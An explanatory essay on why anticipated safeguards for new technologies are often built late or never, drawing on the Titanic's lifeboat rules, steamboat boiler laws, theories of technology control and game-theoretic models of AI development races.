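# Why anticipated safeguards for new technologies often never get built

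## What a safeguard is and when it counts as built

A safeguard is a device, rule or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a safety valve on a boiler or a fire drill. People often think of a safeguard only after an accident has shown the need for it. An anticipated safeguard is one that informed people proposed or expected before the technology or its danger was widespread.

Some anticipated safeguards are built in time, some are built decades late, and some are never built. The problem is at least as old as the steamboat boiler, and it has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), where many people once expected developers to keep powerful systems off the internet. Explaining why some precautions become ordinary practice while others remain proposals first requires a clear definition of what it means to build a safeguard.

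### Six stages

A safeguard passes through roughly six stages, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Proposal. Someone describes the precaution and argues for it. It fails here if nobody with the power to act takes it up.
2. Working design. Engineers or officials turn the idea into something that works in practice. Some ideas never get past this point.
3. Adoption by some. A few careful or well-funded organisations put the safeguard in place and the rest wait.
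4. Adoption by nearly all. This is usually the work of a law, an insurer or an industry standard. The holdouts may be few and still account for most of the danger.
5. Operation. People use the safeguard properly when the danger comes. Equipment can sit in place with nobody trained to work it.
6. Upkeep. Parts wear out and skills fade. Rules age too, when the technology changes and the rule does not.

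A safeguard counts as built only when it is working and in use where the danger is. Promises and unused equipment do not count. The stages of building one need not happen in order, as the Titanic's lifeboats show.

### The Titanic's lifeboats

The British liner Titanic hit an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912, on its first voyage, and sank in under three hours. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board died, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *RMS Titanic facts*. The ship had far too few lifeboats. The proposal that such ships carry life-saving gear for everyone was then about 25 years old.

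*Board of Trade's Administration*, part of the official investigation (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, 1912), traces the history of the lifeboat rules. In 1886 the Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, asked three of its officers to study the matter. They found that the law required an emigrant ship with 1,200 people aboard to carry boats for only 216. They recommended doubling the boats and inducing owners to add collapsible boats and rafts until there was room for everyone. In 1887 a House of Commons committee wanted the law to compel ships to carry enough life-saving gear for everyone aboard in moderate weather.

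The result, in 1894, was a table that set lifeboat requirements by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size, regardless of how many people were on board. The top row covered ships of "10,000 and upwards". A ship in that row needed sixteen boats under davits (the cranes that swing a boat out over the side) with 5,500 cubic feet of space in total, and a large emigrant ship without room for everyone in those boats had to provide three-quarters as much space again. That makes 5,500 × 1.75 = 9,625 cubic feet, or places for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each. Ending the table at 10,000 tons made some sense in 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. The same table still applied to the Titanic, which measured 46,328 tons.

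| The Titanic in April 1912 | People |
|---|---|
| Boat places the rules required | 962 |
| Boat places the ship carried | 1,178 |
| People on board | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |
| People saved | 712 |

The inquiry's *Life-saving Appliances* lists fourteen lifeboats for 65 people each, two smaller boats for 40 each and four collapsible boats for 47 each. The owners had provided more than the law required, but the boats had room for only about half of those on board.

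A working design for carrying more lifeboats existed. Alexander Carlisle, who managed the Harland & Wolff shipyard until June 1910, had ordered davits that could each handle four boats. Sixteen sets made 64 boats possible, as he later testified in the Limitation of Liability Hearings' *Deposition of Right Honorable Alexander Montgomery Carlisle*. At 65 people each, those boats would have held 4,160. Carlisle is not an ideal witness, because he later took a financial interest in the davits, and another witness at the British inquiry remembered the yard's own plans as showing two boats per pair of davits. Consistent with that, *The Welin Quadrant Davit for Double-Banked Boats* (1910), in the trade weekly Engineering, describes a ship with a double row of boats throughout. Even two per pair would have meant 32 boats and about 2,080 places, nearly enough for everyone on board that night.

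The boats did not follow the davits partly because the owners and the Board of Trade were each watching what the other did. In *Testimony of Alexander Carlisle*, from the British inquiry, Carlisle said that the owners were "entirely waiting to see what the Board of Trade would require". Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, gave the inquiry several reasons for leaving the Board's lifeboat table unchanged. One was that owners were already exceeding it voluntarily, so the state should hold back.

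The Board began a revision in February 1911, after questions in Parliament. One of its surveyors drafted a scale that would have given a ship of this size places for about 2,490 people, before any reduction for watertight compartments. The Board then consulted an advisory committee. The committee's scale, given in the inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, would have allowed a ship with good watertight compartments and a wireless set to sail with places for 830, fewer than the Titanic carried. Carlisle signed that report although he thought it inadequate. The Board's reply, which called for a more thorough revision, is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank, though the inquiry was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier.

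Operation failed as well. There had been no proper boat drill, and some of the crew did not know which boat was theirs. The inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* puts the average load at about 36 people per boat, and one boat with room for 40 left with 12. The boats had 466 more places than there were survivors. The United States Senate Inquiry, in *Abandoning Ship*, whose counts differ slightly, blamed the needless loss of several hundred lives on the failure to fill the boats. More boats alone would not have been enough, and might have helped little, because the crew had not practised loading the ones they had.

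The rule that officials had wanted in 1886 came after the disaster. The inquiry's *Recommendations* called for boats or rafts for all on board, whatever the ship's tonnage, and for weekly drills. Thirteen countries then met in London and wrote a treaty that required boats and lifejackets for everyone, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. Only five of them ratified it. The First World War kept it from coming into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping. Britain did have its own Merchant Shipping Act of 1914, which HM Coastguard describes as reinforcing the same requirement. A successor treaty of 1929 took effect in 1933, according to *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* in the trade publication Ships & Ports. That was more than 45 years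 after the first official proposal.

Upkeep is the stage people tend to forget. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) found that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87 over ten years, all during drills or tests. Complicated release hooks were the worst problem, and crews often did not understand how to reset them. The branch had also heard that some crews no longer thought the drills were safe. If crews avoid practising, a ship can carry every lifeboat the 1914 treaty required and still, like the Titanic in 1912, have no one ready to use them.

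### What might predict the outcome

A predictor is a feature of a technology, a safeguard or its setting that correlates with whether the safeguard gets built. It need not be the cause. Three possible predictors are competition, how quickly the technology spreads and how visible its harm is.

Competition here means that a developer that pays for a safeguard risks falling behind one that does not. *Engineering* explained in 1910 that passengers on many routes could choose between lines and liked clear decks with an open view, so a line that added a row of lifeboats risked losing passengers as well as paying for the boats. After the disaster the Board drafted rules that demanded lifeboats for all, and a member of Parliament speaking for the shipowners attacked them, partly on the grounds that foreign lines would escape the burden (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 October 1912*). Yet the same speaker said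 that a reputation for safe ships brought in passengers and cargo and kept insurance cheap. Competition can encourage or discourage a safeguard, depending on whether customers can see it and care about it.

Diffusion speed is how fast a technology spreads. The faster it spreads, the more there is to change if a safeguard comes later. The Titanic is only a loose example, because there were few giant liners and the lifeboat rule lagged behind their size, not their number.

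Visibility of harm is how readily the public and officials can see a harm and trace it to its cause. Before the Titanic sank in 1912, the harm from carrying too few lifeboats was barely visible. The shipowners' spokesman counted 118 deaths among nine million people carried in twenty years, and knew of no death since 1890 caused by a shortage of lifeboats. The sinking became what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, widely noticed accident that moves a problem up the political agenda.

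Any of several more ordinary explanations might explain what the three suspects seem to explain. One is cost. Carlisle compared ordering lifeboats to ordering suits, saying an owner could have two or three "if you like to pay for them". He called the top weight of the extra boats the serious objection in a ship of the Titanic's size, but thought that ballast might correct it and would hardly affect the running of a big liner. The shipowners warned that so many boats would make smaller passenger ships unstable and destroy the cross-Channel trade. Another possible explanation is that the owner bought the boats and gave up the deck space, while the benefit went to passengers who probably never counted them.

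A mandate is a legal requirement backed by inspection or penalties, and enforcement matters because that backing can be missing. Lawrence Beesley, a Titanic survivor, complained that American rules required more than twice as many lifeboat places as British rules, but that the United States admitted foreign ships that broke them. The number of actors is the number of separate parties that must act before the danger falls. One owner could equip one ship, whereas the treaty needed action by governments that then went to war with each other.

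The last rival explanation is how easily a safeguard can be retrofitted, or added to systems already in use. In its letter of April 1912, the Board saw no difficulty in fitting more davits to new ships if designers knew the rule before they drew the plans, but it worried that ships already afloat would need structural alterations and heavy expense. The Marine Review (1914) reported that the treaty kept this distinction, counting a ship as new if its keel was laid after the end of 1914 and as existing otherwise.

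It is hard to blame the Titanic's shortage of lifeboats on cost or the difficulty of retrofitting, because the davits were already installed and, by Carlisle's estimate, a lifeboat took two or three weeks to build. Competition for deck space, a clean accident record and an outdated rule all favored carrying fewer boats, and one case is not enough to tell which of them mattered most. Finding out requires comparing many cases, and the choice of cases can bias the comparison.

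### Traps in choosing cases

People remember the Titanic's lifeboats because the ship sank. Selection bias is the error of drawing a general lesson from cases people noticed because of how they ended. According to the advisory committee's 1912 report, which the shipowners' spokesman cited in Parliament, the old rules already provided boat or raft places for everyone on 90 per cent of British steamers in the foreign passenger and emigrant trade. Someone who studies only disasters will find competition and delay in nearly all of them, but won't learn how often competition was just as fierce where the precaution was in place on time. The remedy is to start from what people proposed in advance and follow every proposal, including those that succeeded and drew little attention.

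Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was. The officers of 1886 seem prophetic only when quoted selectively. They also wrote that boats in mid-ocean would save few lives unless other ships or the shore were near, and they remarked on how few people the Atlantic trade had lost. Besides the conduct of the owners, Chalmers pointed to stronger hulls, agreed routes that avoided ice, and wireless. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in this explanation but held that it did not justify eighteen years without a revision. Judging officials by what they could have known at the time, as Mersey did, seems right. Even the Board's surveyor who proposed the most generous scale wanted to let ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer boats, and dropped the idea only after the sinking.

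A precaution may also not have been worth having. Over twenty years there were 118 deaths in nine million, or about one in 76,000, and a sensible person could have preferred to spend the money on stronger hulls. More than twelve times as many people then died in a single night. A run of small accidents is poor evidence about a rare, very large one, so the record supported that choice less than it seemed to. But it is just as easy to take excessive precautions, and people have later judged some early ones that way. In 2001 MAIB asked whether ships still needed lifeboats that could sail off on their own, now that a vessel in trouble can summon help automatically, and it urged the IMO to study the matter before more seafarers died practising with them.

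## Theories of why precautions are put off

No engineering problem kept extra lifeboats off the Titanic. Scholars have proposed several general theories of why precautions come late or never. Some concern what people know about a danger, and others concern who would pay to prevent it. A few theories instead predict that companies will take precautions voluntarily. Most of the theories that predict delay fit the Titanic about equally well, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each one.

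### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the best-known theory in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. By the time the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

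Collingridge used the car to show how a technology becomes harder to change as its problems become clearer, according to Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the design of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but change was hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

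The dilemma implies that safeguards are likely to come late for technologies that spread quickly, because there is little time between the first good evidence of harm and the point where change becomes expensive. They are also likely to come late for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge thought made mistakes slow and costly to undo.

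This theory has difficulty explaining anticipated safeguards, since by definition somebody foresaw the danger. A defender can reply that foreseeing a danger doesn't prove it is real. The officers who recommended more lifeboats in 1886 had no great disaster to point to, and an official could reasonably have wanted more evidence. The theory would be seriously weakened if safeguards were often left out even where the danger was well understood and the fix was cheap. The Titanic is fairly close to being such a case.

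Edward Parson, a legal scholar, thinks the historical record is better than the dilemma implies. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), he treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and asks how each varies from case to case. Regulators have done well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits known pollutants. In such cases, regulation usually lags at first and then catches up.

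Nuclear power and aviation went well for a different reason. Nobody can calculate the risk of a rare, complicated failure with much confidence, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, they can build in several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict safety in principle. Parson also counts some hazardous scientific research, such as early recombinant DNA experiments, as a success, because funders can attach conditions or stop the work. This claim is weaker because, as Parson concedes, an experiment that ends without catastrophe may have been well managed or merely lucky.

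The hard cases include harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, and harms that depend on how people choose to use a product, as with smartphones and driving. Parson adds technologies, including artificial intelligence, that are so loosely defined that a rule can easily cover the wrong things. The prediction that follows is more specific than Collingridge's. A new mechanism of harm should delay safeguards more than a new technology does. Climate change is hard to explain by knowledge alone, because scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century. Parson blames much of the later controversy on people with a stake in avoiding controls.

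Scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma pay less attention to his remedies, as Genus and Stirling complain. Collingridge wanted corrigible technologies, meaning technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. This favours building small units rather than giant ones and keeping several options available. Competition can work against this when rivals have all committed to the same future for a technology, because they try to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives.

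Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it to buy. If air pollution from cars was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. This is a good objection to buying flexibility everywhere, but it is less damaging to Croy's own, more modest suggestion that some corrigible options should always be under development.

Parson would accept more control under uncertainty, including earlier intervention, if officials could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned. The lifeboat table of 1894 illustrates what happens when rules are not adjusted in this way. Parson would also give technical bodies more authority, and admits that this takes some away from democratic ones. Genus and Stirling, by contrast, conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation, and they fault Collingridge for never explaining how people with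 little power would get a say. They also admit that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems that need large and urgent change.

### Preventive innovations

People may be slow to adopt a good safeguard even when it is on sale and everyone knows about the danger. Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas and products spread, used the term "preventive innovations" for things people must adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. His chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (put online in 2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to the delay before any reward.

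In Rogers's general theory, people take up an innovation faster when it has a clear advantage, fits their habits, is simple, can be tried first and produces results that others can see. Prevention tends to do badly on several of these counts. Its benefit is that something does not happen, which is hard to observe. When a farmer plants a better variety of wheat, the farmer and the neighbours see a bigger harvest within the year, but someone who installs a burglar alarm and is never burgled cannot know whether the alarm did anything. Bertrand (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, used Rogers's list to analyse why the behaviour that prevents HIV infection is hard to spread.

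If Rogers is right, a safeguard should spread faster when it gives frequent signs of working or has an immediate side benefit. Campaigns can help too, and according to the chapter, those built on diffusion theory have tended to do better than other preventive efforts. It would count against the theory if nearly everyone quickly adopted a safeguard whose benefit was invisible, without a law requiring it.

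Rogers's examples mostly involve people protecting themselves or their families. A large company can collect statistics over thousands of voyages or flights and so detect a benefit that no individual could see. But statistics on a rare disaster can mislead it just as badly, as they misled British shipowners before 1912.

### External costs and liability

With many industrial safeguards, one party pays and another benefits, whereas the buyer of flood insurance gets the payout. An external cost is harm to others that the people causing it do not pay for. According to Parson, an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many.

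For example, a hypothetical safeguard costs a company $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would do $500 million of damage to outsiders, the safeguard prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, more than twice its cost. But a company that pays for none of the damage still loses $2 million a year by installing it.

The standard remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. A company liable for all the damage would save $5 million in expected damages, so even a purely selfish company would install the safeguard. But a company with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected saving is only $1 million, less than the safeguard costs. The same is true of a rich company if victims can trace only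 a fifth of the damage to it. Liability is therefore weakest for enormous harms and for harms with obscure causes. Compulsory insurance can help when a company's assets are too small to cover the damage, but not when victims can't prove who caused it.

This theory predicts that safeguards will come early where the likely victims are customers or workers who can sue, and late where they are scattered strangers. It doesn't depend on competition, so a monopoly that neglects its neighbours' safety is as much evidence for it as similar neglect in a crowded market. If companies routinely skipped cheap precautions that mainly protect themselves, that would count against the theory, because it would suggest ignorance or bad habits more than costs falling on others.

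### The race to be first

Competition gives developers a separate reason to skimp on precautions, even if they would suffer in a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the standard model of this in *Racing to the precipice*. They designed it for AI but note that it could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, when a rival's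 success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. There are two payoffs for the follower to compare:

- Overtaking wins the race with a project that succeeds with probability s − d, so it is worth about s − d.
- Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's project succeeds with probability s and its success is worth 1 − e to the follower.

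The follower is indifferent when s − d = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = d/e. If the leader were more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners and overtaking, while a less careful leader would be taking unnecessary risks. So the leader chooses d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Overtaking is worth 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 to the follower, and losing is worth the same, (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The leader is no more capable than before, but it can take more care because the follower minds losing less and is less willing to gamble. People seem to behave a little like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in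 a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

Adding teams usually makes the race less safe because it shrinks the leader's average lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). In their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The following figures come from putting µ = 0.5 and e = 0.8 into the paper's formulas.

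| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Only its own capability | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Every team's capability | 79.2% | 89.6% |

Both findings have exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Letting teams see each other's capabilities can also be safer than letting each see only its own, as it is in the table.

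Armstrong and colleagues leave out liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster must also pay damages worth a fifth of the prize. Overtaking at safety s − d is then worth (s − d) − 0.2 × (1 − s + d) to the follower. With the original lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, setting this equal to (1 − e)s gives the leader a safety of 0.44 instead of 0.25. The moderate penalty has a large effect because it makes overtaking at low safety less attractive. This assumes that a court able to award damages and a company able to pay them still exist after the disaster.

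The model predicts the least care where rivals are numerous, hostile and closely matched, and where skipping precautions saves a lot of time. It would count against the model if closely matched rivals took as much care as a firm with a comfortable lead, or if a dominant firm were as careless as everyone else. Its most questionable assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, since real developers watch one another for years and can change their minds.

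### Race models of 2025 and 2026

Some newer models mostly reinforce the old result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, adding more firms increases both speed and danger. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

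Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but reduces the danger when there are few firms and increases it once the number of firms passes that same threshold. With only a few competitors, firms with more resources can increase safety along with speed. Limiting access to computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI, could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms.

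Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the roles of external cost and competition among three AI companies. Each company ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and each wants to reach the prize first. When they race, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, so the comparison between the race and the common rule is more informative than the figures themselves.

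Removing the contest for the prize before the external cost closes more than 90 per cent of that gap in risk. The order matters because a company that ignores most of the danger also weighs the prize more heavily. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if racing instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. So the contest probably matters a great deal, but the external cost is too large to dismiss. Caution by one company achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals only partly slow down.

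Gan's model partly reverses the finding that openness is dangerous. If every company published its technical findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues had instead considered teams that know how strong their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' discoveries. Gan points out that in practice companies publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

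In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can watch each other and decide when to stop for good. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, but if the risk is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too. The firms then need to coordinate, and information helps because a firm that stops can count on its rival seeing it. Both may race until disaster is certain if news travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other would probably never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt a firm to keep going until its rival has stopped.

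The clearest reversal is in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. The outcome then depends on a summary measure of the danger of racing:

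- Below 0.5, racing is the only one of the two patterns that can last.
- From 0.5 to 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety research can last.
- Above 1, only keeping pace can last.

In the middle range of danger, whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. Above 1, a leader gains from slowing at least briefly even if its rival never does, because danger depends on the leading firm and a pause by the leader protects both. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding accumulating catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. Secrecy partly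 offsets the incentive to slow down, because the longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone reacts.

Greater danger, then, can produce more caution if firms believe in the danger and can see what their rivals are doing. The visibility of harm therefore matters even before an accident. But this result depends on a disaster ruining careful firms along with careless ones, and few technological harms have done that. Other shipping lines kept operating after the Titanic sank. The models are also highly simplified. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, so in its basic form it cannot show whether racing reduces funding for safety research.

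### Shared reputations and careful buyers

A milder version of shared ruin is common. If the public cannot tell companies apart, an accident at one hurts them all, so each has a reason to monitor the others. Suppose an accident at any one of ten companies would cost each of them $50 million in lost business. A safeguard at one company costs $2 million and lowers its chance of an accident by one percentage point. On average, that saves each company $0.5 million, or $5 million across the industry. No company would spend $2 million to save itself $0.5 million, but each would be better off if all ten bought the safeguard.

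Companies that share a reputation have a motive to police one another, but also a motive to cheat. To police one another, they need inspections and some way to punish or expel a member. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant suggests that AI developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, and use it to "police each other". Such an insurer could charge careless members more or refuse to cover them.

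The argument works best for a small industry whose companies the public sees as much the same. It fails if customers move from the company that had the accident to its competitors, because the competitors then benefit from the accident. Scandals that raise competitors' sales would count against it, as would industry bodies that never expel anyone.

Buyers may also reward safety directly, as the shipowners' spokesman believed, and then competition should produce more precautions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds both effects in a single model. In it, one company supplies a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part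 of the value of the safety it provides.

Buyers have the most reason to care about harm to themselves. If buyers drive safety, precautions that customers can see and benefit from should come early, even in fiercely competitive markets, while precautions that protect strangers should lag, much as the theory of external costs predicts. Measuring how much buyers actually pay for safety requires market data.

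### Slow diffusion and "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will spread too fast for safeguards to keep up. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products and the spread of those products through society, and stresses the gap between a capable model and a useful product. They expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, according to the magazine Prospect. One of their reasons is that caution about safety slows diffusion. AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in hospitals, and unusual situations on the road have delayed self-driving cars. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts their point about slow diffusion but argues that they understate how much AI will change human life.

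A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that if AI's effects will arrive slowly, laws written now against catastrophic harm would be premature and would probably aim at the wrong targets. This advice follows from the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The obvious reply, from the late half, is that waiting for better knowledge gives the technology time to become entrenched.

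Slow diffusion is plausible in hospitals and on roads, where doctors, regulators and insurers can refuse unproven products. Rapid adoption there without serious testing would be evidence against this prediction. Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about the dangers in the race models, which arise while a company is developing a system and do not depend on how widely it is adopted.

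## Case histories: precautions that came decades late

Steamboat boilers, leaded petrol and train collisions are three well-documented cases of delay, all of which began in the United States. In each, somebody proposed a workable precaution early, but it took at least 28 years to become general practice. Boiler explosions were highly visible, while lead poisoning from car exhaust was nearly invisible, so the cases give some idea of how much the visibility of a harm affects the delay.

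### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi, Ohio and other western rivers needed light, powerful engines to fight the current, so they used high-pressure steam. Hot flues ran through the water in the boiler. If the water fell below the flues, the iron overheated and weakened, and Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the usual margin at only about an inch. The engine drove the pumps that refilled the boiler, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that this is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

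Good remedies for boiler explosions had been proposed by 1824. A committee of scientists and engineers set up by Philadelphia's City Councils recommended that every boiler be pressure-tested and fitted with two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. Both measures were already in use in France. The committee sent its findings to the state legislature, which did not make them binding. In 1824, after the steamboat Aetna blew up in New York and killed 13 people, a committee of Congress recommended similar measures, copied from a British parliamentary report of 1817, but Congress passed no law.

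Steamboat owners resisted safety measures partly because of money. A safety device could cost $150 or more, and many owners thought wrought iron was too expensive for boilers. They also hired barely trained engineers who worked for less, which drove careful ones out of the trade. Racing between boats added to the danger. Bernhardt cites an account from 1830 of a captain who, when another boat caught up, jumped on the safety valve and swore to "beat her, or else blow up". Bored passengers often encouraged such races. But engineers also had a legitimate reason to resist limits on pressure. The current could sweep an underpowered boat onto rocks or into another vessel, and such accidents had drowned many more passengers than explosions had killed.

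People also disagreed about why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. State rules did little because a boat might pass through ten states on the lower Mississippi alone, and *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) adds that Congress seriously doubted its power to interfere with private property.

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing between 40 and 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia, a society for applied science, to investigate boiler explosions. Historians usually count this as the first federal research grant. The Institute's team, led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, ran experiments for about five years and burst test boilers in a quarry. They found that boiler water did not turn into explosive gas, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden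 rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure, contrary to what many engineers believed.

These results could have ended much of the argument, but only 500 copies of the 1836 report were printed separately, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office published long extracts in an edition of 10,000. In Collingridge's dilemma, a society either has knowledge or lacks it, but for those 13 years the knowledge available in Philadelphia had not reached most people on the Mississippi.

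The first federal law on steamboat boilers came in 1838. The Senate had already passed a bill when the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati that April, killing about 150 people, and the disaster led the House to act. The law was weak. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner. Nobody defined a safe boiler, and pressure tests weren't compulsory. The law did make an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because steamboat owners seldom had enough money to be worth suing. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the law on safety. Their figures imply that explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people between 1839 and 1852.

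Congress passed a much stronger law on 30 August 1852, 33 days after a steamboat disaster on the Hudson. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, reports that the Henry Clay had been racing a rival and that at least 70 people died. Bernhardt shows that Congress was already working on the law in 1850, before the disaster. The law required a locked safety valve and a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Water barely expands when a boiler fails, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test without exploding. Inspectors also gained the power to license engineers and pilots, and the government began paying for the inspections. The two main proposals of 1824 had taken 28 years to become compulsory.

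The effect was large. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened from 1853 to 1860. Explosions per mile travelled were 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 and 42 per cent below it in 1860. By their figures, explosions killed 1,191 people in the eight years up to 1852 and 578 in the next eight, although travel had grown by more than 70 per cent.

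Some of that improvement may have come from pumps that kept working while the boat was stopped, better water gauges and stronger boiler ends, which all spread at about the same time. But when the economists tried dating the change to 1848 or 1850, they found nothing significant, which favours the law as the explanation. They also stress that travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, and that the risk of dying in an explosion was of the same order as the risk of dying on the road for much of the twentieth century. The industry was therefore not out of control, but if the law prevented over half of the remaining explosions, the falling death rate was a poor excuse for leaving out the simple test it finally required.

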